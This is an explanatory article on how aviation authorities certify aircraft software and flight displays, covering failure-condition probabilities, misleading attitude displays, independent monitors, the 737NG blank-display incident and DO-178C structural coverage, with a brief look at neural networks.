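# Safety certification of aviation software and flight displays, and whether machine learning can meet the same standard of evidence

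## What an applicant must show before an aircraft system is approved

In airworthiness certification, a government authority decides whether an aircraft's design is safe enough for service. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Their engineers examine the structure, the engines and the systems, meaning the computers, displays, sensors and hydraulics through which a crew flies the airplane. Engineers have traditionally specified in advance how each system should behave, and programmers have written its software to match. Some manufacturers and researchers now want to use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Whether a network could get the same approval depends on what evidence the authorities accept and why.

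### Showing and finding

A company that wants to sell a new model of airliner applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design. Under US rules, the applicant must *show* that the design complies. Section 21.20 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 21.20) requires it to present evidence that the design meets every applicable rule, explain to the FAA how it established this, and certify in writing that it has complied. The FAA then judges the evidence and decides whether to *find* compliance, though it may delegate part of that judgement to the manufacturer's employees. Because the burden of proof is on the applicant, the FAA can withhold approval over a gap in the evidence even if its engineers have found no fault in the design.

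The binding rules for airliners and larger business jets are in part 25 of title 14, and many of them specify a result but leave the method open. The FAA describes methods it will accept, called means of compliance, in its advisory circulars. The circular on system safety, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), opens with a notice that its methods are not the only acceptable ones and that its contents lack the force of law. An applicant may propose another method, and the FAA will consider it.

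Both regulators and applicants can depart from the published guidance. The FAA's circular on cockpit screens, *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), reserves the agency's right to demand more evidence or a design change if it comes to believe that an applicant could follow the circular and still break the rule. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) similarly allows an applicant to use an alternative method for software if the method meets the relevant requirements, ensures an equivalent level of software safety and has EASA's approval. For a novel or unusual design feature, the FAA can also issue special conditions, which are rules for that particular design.

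### The two rules that cover nearly everything on board

Sections 25.1301 and 25.1309 apply to almost all equipment in an airliner. The FAA rewrote both in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024.

Section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function, to carry a label giving its identification, function or operating limits, and to be installed according to the limitations specified for it. Until 2024, the equipment also had to "function properly when installed". The FAA removed that requirement because it did not want to apply it to equipment that isn't needed for safe flight.

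Section 25.1309(a) now sets the requirement that equipment work. Equipment that the certification or operating rules require, or whose improper functioning would reduce safety, must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". Other equipment, such as seat-back entertainment, need only be harmless, whether it is working or broken. The FAA has acknowledged that it can approve this second kind of equipment even if it may not perform as intended. Equipment may therefore have flown on a certified airplane without anyone having shown that it works.

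Paragraph (b) of the same section covers failures, and most of the work of certification goes into meeting it. Paragraph (c) requires the airplane to give the crew information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act. Paragraph (e) requires the applicant to set up any scheduled maintenance that the safety analysis relies on.

The 2024 rule's list of definitions does not include "intended function." In practice, the term refers to the applicant's own statement of who will use the system, for what task and under what conditions. The wording matters because the FAA measures the rest of the evidence against it. For example, a moving map that helps pilots keep their bearings at an unfamiliar airport can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in a map used for steering along a taxiway in fog.

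Before 2024, the rule covered "any foreseeable operating condition", a wording preserved in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*. For displays, the FAA had already explained this as the full environment in which the display is assumed to operate, given its intended function, including emergencies. The FAA's circular for the new wording is more specific, listing the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, any change to that envelope in abnormal or emergency procedures, and outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning, precipitation and strong radio fields. It also lists conditions inside the airplane, such as vibration, leaking fluids, heat from neighbouring equipment and uneven electrical power. Certification standards and precedent limit the severity of these conditions, so an applicant does not have to plan for the worst storm imaginable.

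### How bad, and how often

A failure condition is an effect on the airplane, or on people in or near it, that failures or errors help cause. Applicants classify these conditions by severity, and more severe conditions must be less likely. The table below uses the FAA's classes and probabilities. Its last column lists the software levels of DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Level A requires the most rigorous development.

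| Failure condition | Effect, in brief | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
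| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Regulators disagreed about the boundary between the last two classes. Canada's aviation authority wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and the need to stay consistent with EASA.

Engineers calculate the probability as a fleet-wide average, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the life of all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one expected occurrence in a billion hours, which a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flying 3,000 hours a year each would take about 333 years to accumulate.

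The FAA explains the origin of that number in an appendix. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. Adding up every hazard on an airplane was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the values because the airplanes designed under them have had an acceptable record. It adds that they are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

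Section 25.1309(b) also prohibits designs in which a single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. If a catastrophe requires two failures and the first can go unnoticed for many flights, the applicant must keep the probability that this hidden failure is already present to 1 in 1,000 or lower. If it is exactly 1 in 1,000, the second failure may occur no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

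### Mistakes in the design

These calculations suit parts that wear out or break. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from the record of other relays, and a second relay gives protection if the two fail independently. A mistake in a program, however, is present in every copy from the first day, and a second computer running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment.

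The FAA notes that engineers have traditionally caught development errors in simple devices by testing exhaustively and inspecting the result. These methods are inadequate for complex or tightly connected systems, because either nobody can determine all the states the system might enter or there would be too many tests to run. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous this work must be.

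Four industry standards describe most of that work. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the first two, and RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, publishes the other two.

- **ARP4754B** is the guide to developing the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it to turn functions into requirements and to assign each function and item a level of rigour.
- **ARP4761A** contains the methods of safety assessment. Among them are the functional hazard assessment, which identifies and classifies failure conditions, and the fault tree, which traces a failure condition back to the combinations of events that could cause it.
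- **DO-178C** covers software, with objectives that grow stricter from Level D to Level A.
- **DO-254** does the corresponding job for airborne electronic hardware, such as custom chips.

If a safety assessment classes a wrong indication as catastrophic, the software that could cause it will normally be Level A, and its developers must meet every DO-178C objective for that level. All four documents are means of compliance, and an applicant could in principle satisfy section 25.1309 without them.

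### What it takes to show that something works

To show that a system works, a test or analysis must have a result that would probably have been different if the system were faulty. Part 25 does not state this principle explicitly, but tests and analyses would have little point without it. The probability of the observed result E must be high if the system is sound, written P(E | sound), and low if it is faulty, written P(E | faulty). "Probably" means that P(E | faulty) must be below one half, and it would have to be far lower for a catastrophic failure condition. A system can also be faulty in many ways, and a result that rules out one fault may provide no evidence against another.

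A hypothetical altimeter illustrates the difference. An altimeter measures outside air pressure and converts it to a height. The designers of this one smoothed the pressure signal to stop the digits flickering, but they smoothed it too heavily, so the reading lags the true height with a time constant of six seconds. In a steady descent at 6,000 feet per minute, or 100 feet per second, the altimeter reads 100 × 6 = 600 feet too high.

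The maker's pilot first takes a customer up on a calm morning and cruises at 10,000 feet, where the altimeter agrees with the standby instrument. The flight impresses the customer, but it is no evidence about whether the altimeter lags, because a sluggish altimeter and a good one give the same reading in level flight.

Next a technician puts the altimeter in a pressure chamber. She changes the pressure in steps equivalent to 1,000 feet, waits 30 seconds after each, and accepts any reading within 20 feet of the correct altitude. Thirty seconds is five time constants, so the lag then accounts for only about 7 feet of error (1,000 × e⁻⁵), and the altimeter passes. A badly calibrated sensor would have failed, so the maker now has some evidence about calibration, but the wait was too long for the test to reveal the lag.

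A showing of compliance starts with the system's intended function. For example, an applicant states that pilots will use its altimeter in climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute. Its engineers use that rate to set a limit on lag, then design a test in which the chamber pressure changes continuously at the same rate. The altimeter fails because its reading is off by 600 feet. After the designers correct the filter that caused the lag, a pass on this test counts as evidence, because the old filter failed it. The applicant must then do the same for vibration, lightning, a blocked air inlet, a frozen display and software errors, and FAA engineers can ask which fault each piece of evidence would have exposed.

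Even so, the applicant's evidence covers only what someone thought to check. If nobody had written down the descent rate, nobody would have written a test for it, and the file would have looked just as complete. The FAA acknowledges that compiling a complete list of failure conditions takes experienced engineering judgement, and it wants applicants to identify and justify the assumptions and data behind every analysis. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had pressed for this in designs with new technology, and it recommended written guidance and training for the FAA's certification engineers.

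### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer, such as the position of a runway. The weights determine how much each number counts towards the next. Developers collect training data, perhaps 90,000 photographs with the runway marked by hand, and a training program adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the gap between the network's answers and the marked ones. Nobody writes the rule for recognising a runway. A network can do well on those photographs by fitting details peculiar to them, so the developers keep back a test set, say 10,000 photographs that are not used in training. If the network gets 50 of them wrong, its estimated error rate on unseen photographs of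 the same kind is 0.5%. If none of the 10,000 shows a runway under snow, the network could fail in snow without raising its measured error rate.

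## Flight displays and the danger of misleading information

The altimeter that lagged by 600 feet still showed a steady, believable number, and a pilot descending through cloud would have had little reason to doubt it. The FAA calls this misleading information, meaning incorrect information that the crew does not detect because it looks correct and credible in the circumstances. An altimeter that reads zero at cruising height has a far larger error, but it isn't misleading because no pilot would believe it. An error that a monitor has pointed out to the crew isn't misleading either.

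The FAA published its first guidance on cockpit screens in 1987, when the screens were cathode-ray tubes that directly replaced mechanical dials. Today's screens combine data from many sensors and computers. The FAA says in the current edition, advisory circular AC 25-11B, that combining data this way may make an airplane easier to fly but also make it harder to work out how the displays could fail and how much harm a failure would cause.

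That edition dates from 2014, and the FAA has since drafted a Change 1. The draft clarifies what must stay on the screen when pilots remove clutter, and updates references. Its list of replacement pages does not include the table of attitude failures or the chapter on showing compliance. The FAA does not appear to have issued the change. In December 2025 it still listed the 2014 edition as active, with no Change 1. The draft is also missing from a later FAA list, *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, which has deadlines in December 2026.

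### When a wrong display is worse than a blank one

An attitude display shows the airplane's pitch and roll against an artificial horizon. In a typical airliner the captain and the first officer each have a primary display, and a separate standby instrument backs up both. The FAA gives these example classifications for attitude failures:

| What fails | Failure condition | Required rarity |
|---|---|---|
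| All attitude displays, standby included, are lost | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |
| All primary attitude displays are lost | Major to hazardous | Remote to extremely remote |
| Both primary displays are misleading | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |
| One primary display is misleading | Hazardous | Extremely remote |
| The standby display is misleading | Major | Remote |
| One primary display is misleading and the standby is lost or wrong | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |

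If both primary displays go blank, the crew notice at once and switch to the standby instrument. Flying on it adds work and leaves less margin for further problems, so the failure is classified as major or hazardous, depending on the design of the rest of the system.

If both primary displays show the same wrong attitude, nothing prompts the crew to look elsewhere. Suppose an airplane in cloud rolls slowly into a 30-degree bank while both screens show the wings level. The pilots may not feel the slow roll, and if they trust the screens, they will not correct the bank. The FAA describes the standby instrument as an independent third source that can settle a disagreement between the primary displays, but in this case a pilot who checks it will see one instrument disagreeing with two.

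A blank display is therefore safer only while the crew can still see a correct one. In cloud or on a dark night, the crew cannot see the natural horizon, and the human sense of balance cannot replace it, so losing every attitude display is catastrophic too. In the last row of the table, one primary display is wrong and the standby is not working, so the crew may see two different horizons and be unable to tell which is right. The FAA sets the same safety objective for this as for losing every attitude display.

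Engine instruments follow a similar pattern. In its examples, the FAA rates the loss of required indications on more than one engine as hazardous, but a misleading indication on more than one engine as catastrophic. If the instruments show more thrust than the engines are producing during takeoff, the airplane can run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle after leaving it. The FAA says it has debated the catastrophic classification many times and kept it. For vertical speed, however, it rates a total loss and a misleading reading on both sides as major.

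The FAA drew these examples from systems it had already certified, and they do not replace an applicant's own safety assessment. An extra function or a weaker backup can make a failure more serious. The FAA must agree with the classification. If the severity is in doubt, the applicant may have to confirm it through laboratory, simulator or flight tests.

### A budget for wrong attitude

The circular expresses these objectives in words, but the numerical limits behind them (10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one) make it possible to work out what a design needs. Take an invented airplane in which each primary display shows an undetected wrong attitude once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the two displays err independently, the chance that both do so in the same hour is

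10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the catastrophic limit.

Now suppose that 1% of the errors have a cause that affects both displays, such as a bug in software that both of them run. These errors arrive at a rate of

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

and each one produces two wrong displays. The design is now a hundred times over the limit. Coincidences between independent errors, which were the whole of the first calculation, contribute only about a thousandth of the total.

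Making each display more reliable reduces shared errors less than it reduces independent coincidences. If the maker cuts each display's error rate by a factor of ten, independent coincidences become a hundred times rarer, but shared errors become only ten times rarer and still exceed the limit by a factor of ten. Adding a third display with the same software doesn't protect against a bug in that software. To meet the limit with the original displays, the maker would have to reduce the shared fraction to about one error in 11,000. That fraction is too small to measure directly, because 11,000 errors would take about 1.1 billion display-hours to accumulate at the original error rate. The maker therefore has to draw the evidence from the design, by showing what the two displays have in common and what they don't.

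Shared causes can also lie outside the software. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, the FAA told operators of Boeing 737NG and 777 airplanes to replace a type of Honeywell display unit because tests had found the units susceptible to radio emissions in the Wi-Fi bands at power levels below those they had to tolerate. A single transmitter could in principle disturb several such units at once.

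The crew can also create a shared cause of error by switching both pilots' displays to one sensor. The FAA requires independent attitude sources for the captain's and first officer's displays, but some cockpits allow this switch after one sensor has failed. Every error in the remaining sensor then appears on both sides. In the invented airplane, if all the errors came from the sensors, the rate of two wrong displays would rise to 10⁻⁵ per hour while the displays shared a sensor. The FAA wants a clear indication on each pilot's side that the information has become vulnerable in this way.

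### Independent monitors and crossed-out data

A misleading attitude on one primary display is classified as hazardous, so its rate must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour. The invented airplane also has a problem here, because its two displays each mislead at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Their combined rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times the limit even if they never fail together. The maker needs a way to catch wrong data before a pilot acts on it.

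The FAA recommends monitoring primary flight information, and it wants the system to respond to an error in a way that ensures the crew will not use the bad data. The display can remove the reading, for instance, or put an "X" through it. Either method turns a misleading display into a lost one, which the crew can recognise and work around. Suppose that a monitor catches 99.5% of errors, including 99.5% of the shared ones, and takes the reading off every display affected:

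| Condition | Rate per hour without the monitor | Rate per hour with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One primary display misleading | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Both primary displays misleading | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Both primary displays removed by the monitor | 0 | about 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ if hazardous, 10⁻⁵ if major |

The design now just meets all three limits. The monitor has not prevented any errors, but it has moved nearly all of the double errors from a condition that is allowed once in a billion hours to one that is allowed at least a hundred times as often.

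This works only if the monitor does not share the displays' faults. A simple monitor might compare the captain's attitude display with the first officer's and raise an alert if they differ. It would catch an error on one side, though it could not tell which side was wrong, and it would miss any error that made both sides wrong by the same amount. A monitor that recalculates the attitude on an identical processor can also miss errors, because a flaw in the processor can produce the same wrong answer twice. The rate at which both displays mislead the pilots would then stay near 10⁻⁷, however many other errors the monitor caught. The FAA therefore advises that the processor that produces a wrong value should not be the one that flags or removes it, and that applicants should consider faults common to identical processors. Engineers have proposed similar monitors to guard neural networks in flight.

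The FAA recommends checking sensor data for range, staleness and validity wherever possible. A range check rejects values the airplane could not reach, and a staleness check rejects values that have stopped updating. Neither would have caught the altimeter that read 600 feet too high, because its reading was plausible and kept changing. Catching it would take a comparison with a second altimeter that did not have the same filter. The FAA warns of a similar fault in airspeed displays, where smoothing can produce an erroneous speed while the airplane accelerates, and suggests using acceleration data to correct the calculation.

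Monitors can also wrongly remove good data. The crew can cope with that while the standby display works, but a fault that blanked the standby as well would be catastrophic. Such a fault is harder to rule out with modern standby displays because they may connect to many other parts of the airplane, including power supplies, sensors and the ports that sample outside air pressure. The FAA wants the safety analysis to show that these connections do not undermine the standby's independence.

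### Saying what the display is for

Because the FAA judges a display against its intended function, the applicant has to describe each function in detail. The FAA will not accept "situation awareness" as a complete description, because the phrase does not identify what the pilots are supposed to be aware of. It offers four questions for checking whether a description is specific enough:

1. Does every system, feature and function have a stated intended function?
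2. What assessments, decisions or actions will the crew base on the display?
3. What other information does the applicant assume the crew will use with it?
4. In what environment will they use it, including their tasks, the phase of flight and the procedures in force?

For a hypothetical screen that shows nearby mountains, the description "improves terrain awareness" answers none of the last three questions. A better description would be that pilots use the screen during descent and approach, by day and night, to notice high ground within ten miles of their route. They still steer by the published approach and obey the separate terrain warning system. From this, an engineer can work out how current the terrain data must be and how far a mountain's displayed position can be from its true position before a pilot draws the wrong conclusion. If the airline later wants its pilots to use the screen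 to steer between mountains, the existing evidence does not cover that use, even though the hardware and software are the same.

### From a description to a test

The FAA lists five means of compliance for displays and decides case by case which ones an applicant needs. A comparison with an earlier product may be enough for mature technology, but a novel, complex or highly integrated design calls for more rigorous methods, such as analysis and flight test.

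The system description comes first and covers the architecture, cockpit layout, operating modes and intended functions. Drawings can show simple geometry, such as whether a screen is where the rule requires it, but they cannot show that the screen displays the right information.

In a statement of similarity, the applicant compares the display with one that the FAA has already approved and supplies data from the earlier installation. The FAA advises care with this method because pilots use the cockpit as a whole. Two displays approved on different airplanes may conflict in the same cockpit, for example if they use the same colour for different purposes.

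Analysis can predict whether a pilot can make out a symbol or how long a task will take. These predictions depend on assumptions about the pilots, their training and the conditions in which they fly. If the method does not come from official guidance or an accepted industry standard, the FAA suggests checking the results with people who use the display.

In an evaluation, the applicant assesses its own design and reports the results to the FAA. The applicant can use anything from a mock-up to a complete cockpit, and can begin early, when changes are still cheap. Evaluations may contribute to a finding of compliance but generally do not constitute one.

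A certification test can look the same to the pilot as a development test, but it differs in three ways. The applicant uses conformed equipment, meaning equipment that matches the final design documents, the test follows an approved plan, and the FAA or its designated representative is present. Each requirement removes a way for a faulty design to get a good result. If the engineers flew a prototype and then rewrote the display software, the prototype's success might be weak evidence that the product works. An approved plan stops the applicant from choosing the pass mark after seeing the data, and a witness makes it difficult to repeat a failed run until one succeeds. A test can still meet all three requirements and be poor if the plan itself is poor.

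### The second after an engine failure

According to FAA guidance, when an engine fails just after takeoff, most airplanes begin to roll and need a new pitch attitude. At the same time, the loss of a generator disturbs the electrical supply, so the attitude display may flicker or restart when the pilots need it more than at almost any other moment. The FAA does not accept the standby display as a solution, because a pilot cannot reliably switch to it, or hand control to the other pilot, quickly enough to prevent an unsafe condition.

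The attitude display should therefore be unusable or unstable for no more than one second. A pilot should be able to recognise valid pitch and roll within that second, and any effect that lasts longer must not stop the pilot from reading the attitude at a glance. The failure should disturb the displays on only one side of the cockpit.

The FAA suggests testing this by cutting the engine's fuel, because experience has shown that the more obvious method, switching off the generator from the cockpit, may not produce the longest interruption. As the engine slows, the generator's voltage and frequency fall gradually, and the displays run on this deteriorating supply until the electrical system detects the failure. For example, a display might recover in 0.4 seconds after the generator is switched off but take 1.6 seconds after a fuel cut. It would pass the switch test, with conformed equipment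 and a witness present, yet take too long to recover in a real engine failure.

The fuel cut may not be the worst case either, because some engine failures, such as a stall below idle speed, may disturb the electrical supply more. Crews cannot reasonably reproduce these failures in flight, so the FAA asks the applicant to identify them by analysis and show that the display meets the same criteria. The evidence for the worst case may therefore be a calculation, with the flight test checking part of it.

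### What pilots' judgements can prove

Much of the evidence for displays is opinion, because no instrument measures whether a screen is confusing and applicants have to ask pilots instead. The FAA wants these judgements from several people, including engineers and human-factors specialists as well as pilots. The applicant should record how it chose them, what experience they had, what kind of data it collected and how. It should give this to the FAA early so that the two can agree on how much weight to give the results, which depends partly on how closely the equipment resembles the real cockpit and how realistic the tasks are.

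An industry standard for liquid crystal displays sets a numerical criterion for mirror-like reflections, but the FAA does not consider that criterion a reliable predictor of whether the reflections are acceptable. It wants crews to judge this by looking at the display and establishing that reflections do not distract them or lead them to misread it.

A panel of pilots can show that similar pilots could read a display and use it to complete the test tasks. It is weaker evidence about uncommon mistakes. If one pilot in ten would misread a symbol, there is about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that a panel of twelve would include no one who does. Pilots also cannot tell whether the data is accurate by looking at the display. A misleading attitude display seems credible by definition, so pilots may rate its clarity as excellent while it shows the wrong bank angle.

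The applicant can make better use of the same pilots by introducing the error on purpose. It can feed a slowly drifting horizon to one display in a simulator and record whether the crew notice, how long they take and what they do next. The result could still count against the design, and it bears directly on the safety assessment. If the applicant has classed a wrong reading as less than catastrophic because it expects crews to spot it, and half of them don't, the classification has to change.

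### The 737 displays that went blank

In 2019 the FAA received reports of three incidents in which Boeing 737NG airplanes flying to Barrow, Alaska, lost all six main display units. The screens went blank when the crew selected an instrument approach to a particular runway, and they stayed blank until the crew selected a different runway. The standby display and the head-up display, which projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, kept working.

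According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019), investigators traced the fault to a combination of two programs. One version of the display software blanked the screens only when the flight management computer, which holds the planned route, was running certain later software. The selected runway also had to have a true heading of 270 degrees and particular latitude and longitude values. Only seven runways in the world, in the United States, Colombia and Guyana, met both conditions.

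Having six screens gave no protection here because they all shared the fault. The crews could still rely on the standby and head-up displays, which were unaffected. This is as expected from the attitude budget, and it supports the FAA's insistence on an independent standby. The crews also knew immediately that they had lost their screens.

The severity of this fault is harder to classify. In its example for attitude, the FAA classifies losing all the primary displays while the standby still works as major to hazardous. Yet the FAA wrote that this fault could prevent continued safe flight and landing, which is close to its older definition of a catastrophic failure condition. One likely reason is that the crew lost the airspeed, altitude and navigation displays at the same time as attitude, while preparing to land. Assessing each kind of information separately could miss the effect of losing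 them all at once.

The case does more to undermine confidence based on trying out the displays. If testers had used the faulty combination of display and flight management software and tried 100 runways at random from a list of 10,000 that included the seven affected ones, they would have had about a 7% chance of finding the fault. The displays would have worked normally on an approach to any other runway with a 270-degree heading, and that would have given no evidence about Barrow. Pilots' opinions of the screens would not have helped, nor would a statement that the display software had worked well with an earlier flight management program.

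By the time it issued the directive, the FAA had confirmed that the faulty display software was gone from all airplanes in scheduled service to the affected airports, but it was concerned about diversions and business jets. Its interim remedy was a page in the flight manual prohibiting pilots from selecting the seven runways with the affected software. The FAA estimated that this would take one hour's work, or $85, per airplane. Boeing then developed new software, and the FAA proposed a replacement rule in August 2023, according to the Federal Register (2024). Aviacionline's *FAA Issues New Airworthiness Directive for Boeing 737 NG Aircraft Due to Software Errors* (2024) reports that the final version, issued in September 2024, makes the updated software mandatory.

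Another system had a fault that, like the 737's, depended on where the airplane was, but it could have been harder for a crew to notice. In December 2019 the FAA received reports of airplanes losing GPS data or getting less accurate positions from it. Investigators found that certain software in a Collins receiver could produce a position error within a funnel-shaped region around the 180-degree meridian. If the position was only slightly wrong, the crew's map would still have looked normal.

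## How DO-178C builds evidence that software is correct

The fault that blanked the 737NG displays had no fixed failure rate. An airline that flew to one of the affected runways with the wrong pair of programs could lose its displays on repeated approaches, while an airline that flew elsewhere might never lose them.

Software fails when a flight produces the conditions that expose a mistake in it, so DO-178C assigns it a level rather than a failure rate. Measuring a failure rate by testing is impractical for the most critical software, because measuring a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour would take far more hours than any test programme has.

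The software level determines how much evidence the software's developers must produce. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, describes DO-178 as dictating an acceptable failure probability, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control, but that limit applies to the failure condition, not the software level.

### Confidence that there is no fault

Most DO-178C evidence comes from examining requirements, designs and code, which can uncover mistakes but cannot show how often a running program fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that assurance work gives confidence that the software has no faults that matter, and that this confidence supports a prediction about failures.

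Let *p* be the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of *n* flights without a software failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term, *p*, does not depend on the number of flights. Suppose *p* is 0.99 and faulty software would fail on average once in ten million flights. Over 100 million flights, faulty software would almost certainly fail, since (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000,000 is about 0.00005. The probability of no failure is still just over 0.99, and nearly all of it comes from *p*.

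Rushby and colleagues believe this explains how software certification already works in commercial aviation. They proposed experiments to estimate *p* but did not give a value for any DO-178C level. In one, certifiers would estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address.

### One requirement, from system to code

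RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, rewrote it as DO-178B in 1992 and updated it as DO-178C in 2011. The FAA recognises DO-178C in its circular AC 20-115D, and EASA's own guidance matches the circular as far as practicable. Each objective in the standard is a result, such as source code that complies with its requirements. The standard describes activities for reaching each result, but developers may propose others.

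As an example, take an invented altitude display with a main sensor and a backup. The designers want it to keep working if the main sensor fails, and they give that job to software. The developers then work down from the system requirement:

- **System requirement:** If the main altitude data is lost, the display shall show altitude from the backup sensor, provided that the backup data is valid.
- **High-level requirement:** If the main sensor marks its data invalid or sends no new value for 0.5 seconds, and the backup sensor marks its data valid, the software shall show the backup altitude with the label "ALT 2" within 0.1 seconds.
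- **Low-level requirement:** Every 0.05 seconds, the source-selection routine shall select the backup if (main_invalid OR main_stale) AND backup_valid.
- **Source code:** `if ((main_invalid || main_stale) && backup_valid) source = BACKUP;`
- **Test:** Send 10,000 feet from the main sensor and 10,040 feet from the backup. Stop the main sensor's updates and check that the display shows 10,040 feet and "ALT 2" within 0.6 seconds.

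A high-level requirement describes what the software does, as seen from the outside. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without asking for more information. If a displayed reading comes from two sensors, a separate requirement would cover the case in which both are bad, for example by having the display put an "X" through the reading.

Reviewers compare each item with the one above it. Here they should notice that the system requirement does not mention 0.5 seconds. The software designers added that figure, and it affects safety. In a descent at 100 feet per second, a frozen reading would be 50 feet too high by the time the software detected it. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The developers must pass it to the engineers doing the safety assessment, who can decide whether a 50-foot error is acceptable.

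The developers also record links between all these items, and the links must work in both directions. A reviewer can trace a requirement down to check whether anyone forgot to code or test it, and trace code back up to find functions that nobody asked for. If a programmer left in a laboratory routine that freezes the display at a chosen altitude, every test of the requirements could still pass, but a reviewer tracing the code would find the routine because it has no requirement above it.

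A link shows only that someone recorded a connection. If the programmer forgot to check whether the backup data was valid, the code could still be linked to the requirement it violates. Finding that mistake takes a careful review or a good test.

### What the levels add

Tables in an annex to DO-178C list the objectives for each level. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables, five of which cover verification of the requirements, the design, the code, the finished program and the verification results themselves. The total numbers of objectives below are from Rushby and colleagues. Level E has no objectives.

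| Level | Objectives | What the tests must cover | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | No coverage of code required | Reviews and tests against high-level requirements |
| C | 62 | Every statement | Low-level requirements, reviews of design and source code, development standards |
| B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision | Checks of verifiability and of compatibility with the target computer, more independence |
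| A | 71 | Every condition within a decision (MC/DC) | Checks of machine code that cannot be traced to source code, still more independence |

Moving from Level B to Level A adds more work than the two extra objectives suggest. A single objective can require a great deal of testing, and the totals do not show how many objectives the developers must meet with independence.

Independence means that someone other than an item's developer, or a suitable tool, verifies it. For quality assurance, it also means having the authority to ensure that problems are corrected. At Level B, independence applies to checks such as whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, the source code complies with the low-level requirements, and the tests achieved the required coverage.

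In the altitude display, a programmer might misread "valid" as "present" and write code that switches to any backup sensor that is sending data. If the same person writes the test, it will probably contain the same mistake and pass. A different engineer working from the requirement is more likely to test a backup sensor that sends data but marks it invalid. But if the requirement is ambiguous, both may misread it in the same way.

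### Measuring what the tests missed

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. The altitude software's decision to switch to the backup data has three conditions, each true (T) or false (F): the main data is invalid (A), the main data is stale (B), and the backup data is valid (C). The software should switch if (A or B) and C.

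Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. The single test TFT does this because it makes the decision true, so the program runs the statement that selects the backup. A program that always selected the backup would also pass this test.

Decision coverage requires the tests to make each decision come out both true and false. TFT and FFT are enough, and they would catch the program that always selects the backup. But the backup data is valid in both tests, so they would miss a program that ignores C and switches to a backup sensor known to be faulty. The display could then show a misleading altitude instead of no altitude.

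Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

| Test | Main invalid (A) | Main stale (B) | Backup valid (C) | Correct program switches? | Program that ignores C switches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes | Yes |
| FFT | False | False | True | No | No |
| FTT | False | True | True | Yes | Yes |
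| TFF | True | False | False | No | Yes |

The correct outcome changes between TFT and FFT, which differ only in A; between FFT and FTT, which differ only in B; and between TFT and TFF, which differ only in C. The faulty program gives the wrong outcome for TFF.

However, a coverage tool would not necessarily have shown that TFF was missing. If the programmer left out C, the tool would measure coverage of only "A or B". TFT, FFT and FTT would achieve full MC/DC of that faulty code, and the program would pass all three tests. A tester would know to include TFF only from the words "and the backup sensor marks its data valid" in the requirement. Coverage analysis finds code that the tests missed, so it cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer never implemented.

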